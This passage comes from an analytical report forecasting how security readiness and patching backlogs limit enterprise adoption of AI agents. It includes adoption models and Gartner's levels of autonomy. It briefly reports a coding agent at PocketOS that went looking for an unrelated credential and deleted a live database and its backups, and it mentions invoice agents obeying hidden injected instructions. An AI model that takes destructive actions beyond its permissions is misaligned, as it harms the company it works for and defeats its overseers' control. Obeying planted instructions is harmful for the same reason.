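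The credit-rating company Moody's found slower patching, with organisations taking a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days to patch other flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). If an organisation fixes the same share of its open flaws every month, a median of *m* days means that it fixes 1 − 0.5^(30/*m*) of them in 30 days, which is about 21% for exploited flaws and 18% for the rest.

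A third set of figures looks much better. Qualys, a security company, gave Verizon more than a billion records of flaws on particular machines. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that within 28 days, organisations had dealt with 65% of cases involving flaws on CISA's list. However, Qualys started counting when CISA listed a flaw, whereas Moody's started at disclosure, and a CISA listing is itself a signal to hurry. Organisations that pay Qualys to track their flaws are also likely to be more careful than most. Even in this group, about 9% of cases seemed to have no prospect of a fix.

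None of these figures captures the surge. Moody's used data from February 2026, and the latest Qualys records are from 2025.

### A backlog example

The following inputs are illustrative. A large firm receives 1,000 relevant flaws a month and fixes 15% of its open flaws each month, which is slightly slower than the Moody's rate of 18%. With *A* arrivals a month and a monthly fix rate of *r*, the backlog *B* changes each month by:

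*A* − *rB*

The backlog stops changing when *B* = *A*/*r*, which is 1,000/0.15, or about 6,700 flaws. If arrivals double to 2,000 a month, the backlog settles at about 13,300. Half of that rise takes a little over four months, because 0.85 to the power of 4.3 is about 0.5.

This assumes that the firm fixes more flaws as more arrive, going from 1,000 a month to 2,000. That may be too optimistic if it can't hire anyone. If it can never fix more than 1,000 a month, the backlog grows by 1,000 a month for as long as arrivals stay at 2,000.

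| Months after arrivals double | Backlog if the firm fixes 15% of open flaws | Backlog if it fixes 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,700 | 6,700 |
| 4 | 9,900 | 10,700 |
| 12 | 12,400 | 18,700 |
| 24 | 13,200 | 30,700 |

Real organisations seem to be somewhere in between. In the Qualys data, the number of cases involving flaws on CISA's list grew by 78% between 2024 and 2025, and the share that organisations closed within 28 days fell from 73% to 65%. Organisations therefore closed about 59% more cases in the first four weeks than the year before, but their workload grew faster. Abbasi argues that manual patching has roughly reached its maximum speed, and that only automation can close the gap. However, Qualys sells such automation, and a 59% increase doesn't look like a hard limit. Some of the increase may come from new Qualys customers, who would have added both more flaws and more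 staff to fix them.

The backlog also depends on how long the surge lasts. Talos expects it to level off once AI has worked through old code. If arrivals doubled for only a year, the firm that fixes 15% of its open flaws would be halfway back to its old backlog about four months after the surge ended. The firm with a fixed capacity of 1,000 would still have about 18,700 open flaws until it expanded that capacity. But the surge may continue for some time, because stronger models may find flaws that today's models miss and developers keep writing new code.

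The order in which a firm fixes flaws matters more than the size of the backlog. A firm that fixes 15% of its flaws a month in no particular order fixes only about 4% of new ones within a week. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). High-severity flaws were exploited within three days on average (Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

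Of the firm's 2,000 new flaws each month, attackers will use only 28 (1.4%). The rest can wait, but nobody can predict exactly which flaws attackers will use. Suppose the firm's method catches 90% of the 28, but only one in ten of the flaws it marks as urgent is among them. The firm would have to rush about 250 fixes a month, well within its capacity of 1,000, but would still miss about three dangerous flaws.

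Waiting for CISA to list a flaw is simpler but can be too slow. On 8 November, several flaws in OpenEMR, a free program for managing patients' records, received CVE numbers. Within 24 hours, attackers were exploiting five of them on VulnCheck's decoy systems. On 4 December, Baines (2026) reported in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that CISA still hadn't listed any OpenEMR flaw.

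A firm can better choose which flaws to patch first by considering where they are. Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti told Krebs on Security that 44% of this year's exploited flaws were in tools for IT management and remote access or in devices at the edge of a network. These systems are often exposed to the internet and have privileged access. Microsoft's *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) similarly recommends ranking flaws by how likely attackers are to use them, how exposed the system is and how far the damage could spread. By that standard, a firm should give higher priority to flaws in systems that an agent can control.

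### How patching could slow agents down

Patching takes time that security teams could otherwise spend securing agents. Krebs on Security reports that the large Microsoft updates are straining corporate security teams, which often have to test updates before installing them. These teams may approve fewer agents as a result, but this is an inference, since nobody seems to have measured it.

The effect could be large in a small company. The wholesaler's seven stages of preparation took 28 weeks when one engineer did them in sequence, and would take 56 if patching took half of the engineer's time. The backlog would delay adoption only if the company waited until it was ready. If it deployed agents on the original date anyway, it would have fewer controls in place and face more risk.

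Unpatched software can also make a hijacked agent more dangerous. Of the 1,093 flaws that Microsoft fixed in November, 535 let an attacker who already has some access to a device gain more. An invoice agent that obeys a hidden instruction could give an attacker that initial access. Least privilege limits what the agent's account can do, but the attacker might use one of these flaws to get around that limit.

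The software flaws are documented, but the claim that agents add to the losses is an inference. Rapid7 found signs of AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. Moody's noted in October that no known criminal campaign had matched the scale of the containment failures during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, though it expected the barriers to fully autonomous attacks to be temporary. Security teams that expect such attacks have good reason to hold back agents on poorly patched systems, but there is no evidence yet of how many are doing so.

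### Agents that do the patching

The backlog could also speed up adoption, because agents might be able to do the patching. In the example, raising the firm's monthly fix rate from 15% to 30% would bring the backlog back to 6,700 even with twice as many arrivals. An agent could read the release notes, install an update on a test machine, check that the usual programs still work and then install it everywhere else.

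Software makers already use AI for part of this work. Microsoft credits AI with helping to fix flaws as well as find them. There is less evidence that customers use agents to install fixes. *Gartner预警：2028年四分之一安全漏洞源于智能体滥用* (张, 2026) reports that Gartner put "autonomous exposure remediation", in which software closes security weaknesses by itself, among its ten strategic technology trends for 2027. This is better evidence of what vendors will sell than of what customers will use. Gartner also predicts that 25% of corporate security breaches in 2028 will trace back to misuse of AI agents, because companies manage machines' permissions badly.

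A patching agent's permissions need to be set with particular care. It needs administrator access to many machines to install updates across a company, so an attacker who hijacked it could do far more damage than one who hijacked an invoice agent. The companies with the longest patching backlogs may also be the least prepared to give an agent that access safely.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* suggests using AI to decide which patches matter most, but recommends that a person approve any action that has a high impact or changes a system's state. Installing an update changes a system's state, so on a strict reading an agent would have to wait for approval each time, and approval is already one of the steps that delay updates. A company could reduce the delay by approving updates in batches. It could also let the agent update office laptops without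 approval, since a bad update there is usually easy to undo, but require approval for the server that handles payments.

Some companies don't need an agent to patch their software. Browsers and operating systems can already update themselves, and a small wholesaler may get most of the benefit by turning on automatic updates. An agent is more useful to a company with old or customised software, where someone has to work out what an update might break.

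Security teams are cautious about using agents in their own work. In the Flashpoint survey, 25% of teams were actively using them, 20% were running a closed pilot, 35% were considering adoption within 12 to 24 months and 20% had no plans. The share using agents would reach at most 80% within two years, and only if every pilot succeeded and every team considering agents adopted them. The share that lets agents install patches must be lower than 25%, perhaps much lower. Palmer's list of tasks includes looking up information, ranking alerts and blocking suspicious internet addresses, but not installing updates.

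Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. About half of the teams expected their budgets to grow over the next year, and none expected a cut. Some worried about leaked data, regulation and whether they could audit an agent's work. One respondent said an agent that is "confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". That worry is reasonable for patching, because a bad update can stop a business as effectively as an attack.

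The backlog could therefore lead a company to adopt patching agents sooner and invoice agents later. The same few people may have to approve both, and they have more to gain from the patching agent because it takes over some of their own work.

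## The forecast recalculated with security readiness as a limit

A forecast that assumes organisations will adopt agents regardless of security needs only one curve, for how many organisations want agents. Adding a second curve, for how many can secure those agents, shows how many years earlier adoption comes under that assumption. The numbers below are round guesses that loosely fit the surveys, so they are useful for comparing assumptions but not for predicting dates.

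### Two curves and a bypass share

Let *A* be demand, the share of organisations that want a certain kind of agent and think it reliable enough to use. It follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 1.2 a year and reaches half of all organisations at the start of 2027:

*A*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.2(*t* − 2027.0)))

(Dates are in decimals, so 2027.0 is the start of January 2027 and 2027.5 is the start of July.)

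Let *R* be readiness, the share that meet the security requirements for that agent. It grows at only 0.5 a year and starts from 20% at the beginning of 2026, close to Deloitte's figure for mature governance:

*R*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + 4 exp(−0.5(*t* − 2026.0)))

On these curves, demand overtook readiness around September 2025, and by the start of 2027, 50% of organisations will want the agent and 29% will be ready for it.

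Suppose first that the ready are also the willing, so that the organisations keenest on agents are the first to secure them. While demand is below readiness, everyone who wants the agent can deploy it safely. Once demand is higher, the share that deploys is:

*D* = *R* + *b*(*A* − *R*)

Here *b* is the bypass share. Anyone who forecasts adoption "regardless" of security sets *b* to 1, which makes *D* equal to *A* and removes readiness from the forecast. If *b* is 0, *D* equals *R*. Readiness alone then sets the outcome, and more demand would not change it.

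Forecasters have used moving ceilings on adoption before. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, describes a 2009 version of the Bass model by Guseo and Guidolin in which the potential market grows as people learn about the innovation. In this report's model, the ceiling rises with security readiness, and the bypass share accounts for organisations that adopt before they are ready.

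| Bypass share | Half of organisations deploy | 80% deploy | Share deploying at the start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2027.0 | 2028.2 | 92% |
| 50% | 2027.5 | 2029.9 | 72% |
| 25% | 2028.0 | 2030.8 | 63% |
| 0% | 2028.8 | 2031.5 | 53% |

Reducing the bypass share from 100% to zero delays the date when half of organisations have agents by about 21 months, and the date when 80% have them by well over three years. The second delay is longer because readiness grows more slowly than demand. A bypass share of 50% removes about 70% of the first delay, so a forecast of the halfway date that ignores security would be only about six months too early.

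In the faster forecasts, more organisations run agents they can't secure. The gap between demand and readiness is widest in about September 2028, at 39% of all organisations. If every organisation in the gap bypasses the readiness limit, the full 39% are running agents they can't secure. With a bypass share of 50%, the figure is about 20% of all organisations.

The assumption that the ready are also the willing matters less than one might expect. If readiness has nothing to do with demand, the formula becomes:

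*D* = *A* × (*R* + *b*(1 − *R*))

With no bypassing, the halfway mark then moves from 2028.8 to 2029.1. Even if the keenest organisations were the least ready, it would move only to 2029.3. The difference is larger early on. At the start of 2027, with no bypassing, 29% of organisations deploy if the keenest are the most ready, 15% if readiness is independent of demand, and none if the keenest are the least ready. Large firms use AI more and have better security than small ones, so reality is probably closer to the first case.

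### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values. The first two rows vary the bypass share, which is 50% in the other rows. The second row uses the 25–65% range that the surveys suggest for large commercial firms running any kind of agent.

| Input | Values tried | Half deploy | 80% deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass share, full range | 100% to 0% | 2027.0 to 2028.8 | 2028.2 to 2031.5 |
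| Bypass share, large firms | 65% to 25% | 2027.3 to 2028.0 | 2029.2 to 2030.8 |
| Growth rate of readiness | 0.7 to 0.3 | 2027.4 to 2027.7 | 2029.0 to 2032.0 |
| Readiness at the start of 2026 | 30% to 10% | 2027.2 to 2028.0 | 2029.1 to 2031.3 |
| Midpoint of demand | 2026.0 to 2028.0 | 2026.8 to 2028.2 | 2029.7 to 2030.2 |
| Growth rate of demand | 1.6 to 0.8 | 2027.4 to 2027.7 | 2029.7 to 2030.2 |

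If nothing is known about the bypass share, it has the largest effect on the 80% mark. Once the surveys narrow its range, the growth rate of readiness matters more. The date when demand takes off, which most adoption forecasters argue about, has a large effect on the halfway mark but moves the 80% mark by only six months.

The growth rate of readiness is poorly measured. Between Gravitee's two surveys, the share of agents that were monitored and secured rose by one percentage point, which corresponds to a growth rate of about 0.07 a year, far below the assumed 0.5. That figure is for agents, not organisations, and rounding alone could double the change or erase it. It therefore doesn't justify replacing the 0.5, but it does suggest that 0.5 is not a pessimistic guess.

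For large firms' unreviewed agents in work where mistakes have serious consequences, the estimated bypass share is 5–30%. That puts the halfway mark between 2027.9 and 2028.6, and the 80% mark between 2030.7 and 2031.4. Both ranges are probably too early, because fewer organisations want these agents and fewer are ready for them.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas leave out any effect of demand on readiness, though in practice a company usually starts work on access controls because somebody wants an agent. If unmet demand raised the growth rate of readiness from 0.5 to 0.8 starting in January 2027, half of organisations would deploy by 2028.1 and 80% by 2029.8, even with no bypassing. That would halve the delay at the 80% mark. The possibility that demand speeds up readiness is probably a better argument that security will hardly matter than a bypass share of 100%.

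Vendors could also raise readiness in a single step. Suppose the makers of accounting software release an invoice agent in January 2028 with narrow permissions, logs and a payment holding period already set up, and this is enough to make a quarter of the unready organisations ready. Readiness would jump from 40% to 55%. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale when it made automatic checks the default in its coding agent.

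The patching backlog, by contrast, would push the forecast dates later. In a survey for the second quarter of 2026, Gartner (2026) found that AI's discovery of software flaws was the top emerging risk for organisations. If patching took enough of security teams' time to cut the growth rate of readiness to 0.4 from January 2027 onwards, the marks with no bypassing would slip to 2029.2 and 2032.7.

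Competition could raise the bypass share. In the following quarter's survey by Gartner (2026), "AI-driven competitive displacement" entered the top five emerging risks. Executives who worry about losing business to rivals with AI have a reason to deploy before their security teams are satisfied, even though the earlier survey showed growing concern about software.

Demand may level off below 100% for reasons unrelated to security. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, 40% of which reported AI cost savings below 10%. Companies with such small savings may have little reason to secure agents, or to bypass security controls to deploy them.

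Finally, neither curve can fall, though companies withdraw agents after something goes wrong. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports that more than half of British firms say an agent has gone rogue and affected their business or customers. Like ServiceNow's similar figure, this figure can't describe British firms in general. If 40% of the organisations that bypassed security withdrew their agents until they were ready, a bypass share of 50% would in effect become 30%. The halfway mark would move from 2027.5 to 2027.9 and the 80% mark from 2029.9 to 2030.7.

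### Gartner's forecast of demotions

The 40% in that example matches a well-known forecast from Gartner (2026). In May, Gartner predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after an incident in live use.

Gartner's explanation is that companies either lock an agent down or trust it fully. If a company applies the same rules to every agent, it restricts the simple ones too much, which slows projects and encourages employees to build their own. It also restricts the autonomous ones too little, which leads to incidents. Gartner thinks failures are most likely when companies don't distinguish between what an agent can do and what it has access to. This is plausible and fits the procurement agent in the Five Eyes guide.

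The number is harder to assess because Gartner published no method, sample or breakdown by sector. It is also unclear what the 40% is a share of. Only 24% of the large firms in ChapsVision's survey had autonomous agents. If Gartner means 40% of all enterprises, the forecast would be wrong even if all of those firms demoted their agents, unless many more firms deployed them first. If it means 40% of enterprises that have autonomous agents, only about 10% of large firms would need to demote theirs.

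A firm presumably counts toward Gartner's forecast if it demotes a single agent. If a firm has 20 agents and each has a 2.5% chance of demotion, the chance that it demotes at least one is 40%. The forecast could therefore come true even if 97.5% of autonomous agents were not demoted.

Demoting an agent is also different from decommissioning it. A wholesaler that goes back to approving its agent's payments has demoted the agent but still uses it. TechRadar's *Lack of AI governance could force 40% of enterprises to roll back* blurs this distinction by reporting that two in five enterprises will have to decommission their agents, which makes the forecast sound like a retreat from the technology. Gartner doesn't say how much of the 40% is demotion and how much is decommissioning. If most of it is demotion, the forecast hardly changes how many organisations will use agents and mainly concerns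 how much those agents will be allowed to do.

### Delay, a ceiling and a change of form

The tables above show only delays, because both curves eventually reach 100%. In the forecast, an organisation that isn't ready in 2028 becomes ready later, so the end point is the same.

Security would impose a lasting ceiling on adoption if readiness levelled off below 100%. This could happen if organisations lost readiness after gaining it. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) covers seven technology leaders' views on the challenges of 2027, which include agents' permissions and model changes. A company that tested its agent on one model and then switches to another without retesting is no longer ready.

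Suppose 10% of ready organisations lapse in this way each year. The growth of readiness is then:

0.5*R*(1 − *R*) − 0.1*R*

This falls to zero when *R* is 80%, so readiness levels off there. If 20% lapse each year, it levels off at 60%. With a readiness ceiling of *K* and a bypass share of *b*, the final share that deploys is *K* + *b*(1 − *K*). A ceiling of 60% and a bypass share of 25% give 70%, so deployment never reaches 80%. Small firms are the most likely to stay unready permanently, because repeat testing may not be worth the cost for them.

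Public rejection could also cap adoption. Mellor, Mobilia and colleagues (2015), in *Influence of Luddism on innovation diffusion*, added opponents to the Bass model. People who haven't yet heard the case for an innovation may permanently reject it in response to how fast others are adopting it. In this model, an innovation adopted slowly still spreads widely, but fast adoption creates more opponents and severely limits the final spread.

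If agents worked like this, bypassing security would speed up adoption but reduce the share of organisations that eventually adopt. With full bypass and 15% of organisations permanently opposed, 80% would still deploy by 2029.3, two years earlier than in the forecast with no bypassing. Adoption would fall short of 80% only if more than 20% of organisations were permanently opposed. Mellor and colleagues' paper is a mathematical exercise in which opponents react to the speed of adoption, whereas companies would more likely react to incidents.

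The best-supported outcome is that organisations that can't secure an autonomous agent deploy a weaker one instead. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) describes a survey of 500 large organisations by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents were doing simple, rules-based tasks. Only 16% said their security could readily handle threats specific to agents, and 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys and HfS conclude that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling". The survey can't quite establish that, since companies might also choose simple tasks because agents save money only on those. Arun Ramchandran, who runs the engineering company QBurst, told the newspaper that most enterprises can't yet justify the most powerful agents and should use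 cheaper ones.

The model can represent a change of form with two readiness curves, one for each form of agent. Suppose that at the start of 2026, 45% of organisations were ready for an agent whose actions a person approves (the approver level) and 20% for one that acts alone (the observer level), and that both shares grow at the same rate. The 45% is invented, but some gap is realistic, because the wholesaler needed 16 weeks to prepare for the approver level and 28 for the observer level.

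With no bypassing, half of organisations have some kind of agent by the start of 2027, as in the forecast that ignores security. At the start of 2029, 79% have one, but only 53% have an agent that acts alone. The other 26% have settled for one that needs approval. A survey that measured only whether organisations use agents would show little sign of a constraint.

### Which agents pass first

To address the failures it predicts, Gartner recommends matching controls to what an agent is allowed to do. Its four levels of autonomy are easy to confuse with the Knight Institute's five, because "observe" is Gartner's lowest level and "observer" is the Knight Institute's highest.

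| Gartner's level | What the agent may do | Main controls | An invoice agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Read set data sources and show the results to the person who asked | Limited data access, user login, usage logs, basic testing | Finds last year's bill from a supplier |
| Advise | Draft and recommend, while people carry out every action | The above, plus accuracy tests and training in when to rely on the agent | Recommends paying or querying a bill |
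| Act with approval | Act once a person has approved the specific action | Security testing, an approval process with an audit trail, a plan for incidents | Sends a payment after the clerk agrees |
| Act autonomously | Act within set limits, while people review exceptions and logs | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, fast rollback, automatic shut-off, a named owner | Pays small bills from known suppliers |

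An organisation can become ready in stages, moving up this table as it does. The first agents it deploys should be those that have narrow access, take reversible actions, or need a person's approval for irreversible ones.

An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, shows what happens when all three are missing. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how the company's founder gave a coding agent a routine task in a test environment in April. The agent's credentials didn't match, and it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a credential that would let it do so and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion removed the company's live database and its backups. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service.

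A credential limited to the test environment would have prevented the damage. A request for approval, or backups that the same credential couldn't delete, probably would have too. The agent was doing ordinary programming, which is usually among the safest uses. The risk therefore depends on what the agent can reach, and the type of job is only a rough guide to that.

Access can matter more than the level of autonomy. An agent that pays bills under €500 to suppliers already on file, with nobody checking, is at Gartner's highest level. An agent that can access the whole finance system but needs approval from a clerk who approves 300 requests a day is one level lower and probably more dangerous. Speaking to Business Standard, Sharda Tickoo of the security company TrendAI described a similar choice between one "super agent" with full access and several specialised agents with narrow jobs. Companies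 that choose specialised agents could be ready to secure each one sooner, although they would have more agents to track.

The same reasoning predicts differences between sectors, though Gartner doesn't provide a forecast for each one. Software companies will probably allow autonomy early for code that a team reviews before release, and later for changes to live databases. A bank can let an agent block a suspicious card payment because it can lift the block an hour later. It will probably take much longer to let an agent send a large transfer. Hospitals can use agents to draft notes that a doctor reads, but a wrong prescription may do harm before anyone notices. Public bodies will probably let agents answer questions about a benefit well before they let them refuse a claim, even if the applicant can appeal.

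The model's averages hide these differences. A bank could reach 80% for fraud screening in 2028 and still not let an agent make large transfers in 2032, so a single forecast for banks or agents as a whole would not be accurate for either use.

### What this does to AI timelines

AI companies can use agents in their own research before their customers' security is ready. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August, up from none in February. "Led" means that the model can complete most of a task from a brief instruction, still under human supervision. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company.

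These agents have sped up research less than some figures suggest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company's August risk report said it did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Two months later, METR estimated that the speed had roughly doubled.

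The developers' own security can still slow them down, as Anthropic's six-week training delay shows. But this limit depends on one company's readiness, and a company with a large security team and a strong reason to hurry can improve its readiness much faster than the average organisation in the model.

The security constraint should therefore affect forecasts of AI's economic effects far more than forecasts of its capabilities. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In the forecast model, only 53% of organisations are ready for agents at that date. Both could easily be true, because an AI model's ability to train its successor doesn't depend on how many organisations are ready for agents.

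### The link through revenue

Customers' spending can still affect AI capability. If they buy less AI because they can't secure it, developers earn less, buy less computing power and may make slower progress.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the last part of this chain. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, while the computing power used for research and training also grew at a steady rate. Their model makes the two growth rates proportional:

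growth of time horizon = *c* × growth of computing power

If computing power grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast, doubling every 14 months. A forecast based on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, puts the arrival of AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

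Whitfill and colleagues assume that computing power is the only input to better algorithms, so in their model AI that does research can't speed up progress by itself. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself without needing more hardware. The assumption looks weaker now than when they published the model. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI, so the model's result is better read as an upper limit on how much a shortage of money would matter.

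Even on their assumptions, security readiness has a fairly small effect. At the start of 2029, 72% of organisations deploy agents with a bypass share of 50%, compared with 92% if nobody waits. If developers' revenue and computing power fall in proportion, by about 21%, and computing power would otherwise double every year, developers end up about four months behind. With no bypassing, the shortfall is 42% and the delay is between nine and ten months. Under the same assumptions, adoption reaches 80% about 20 months later with a 50% bypass share and 41 months later with no bypassing.

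These delays are probably too long, because a supervised agent still earns money for its developer. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much text its models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). An agent that prepares a payment and waits for a clerk processes about as much text as one that sends it. Supervising agents would therefore cost developers much less than delaying them.

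Current figures don't show much of a constraint either. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. But Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

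Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggested that customers were less impressed with Anthropic's models than with OpenAI's, and that demand may be seasonal. Mowshowitz also mentioned problems with how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model. Of these, data retention is the closest to a security concern, but it is about Anthropic's practices rather than its customers' readiness.

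A shortage of computing power may be limiting Anthropic's revenue more than demand is. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst at the data company PitchBook warned that delays to data centres could force Anthropic to limit usage or delay new customers. If computing power is the main limit, then when one company holds back because its security isn't ready, Anthropic can sell the same capacity to another, and its revenue barely changes.

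The link would matter much more if slow adoption made investors lose confidence, because they might then slow the growth of computing power for years, not just reduce its level. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, about as much as a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and another $378 billion is due by the end of 2030. That $378 billion averages about $116 billion a year, so revenue has to keep growing to cover it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that revenue may not grow at all.

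The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit. If its revenue covered only its other costs, and the later payments came due evenly, that money would pay for the commitments until about the end of May 2028. A funding crisis caused by unready customers would therefore probably come too late to affect Lifland and colleagues' forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027. It could affect forecasts of later developments, especially if AI research still needs much more computing power by then.
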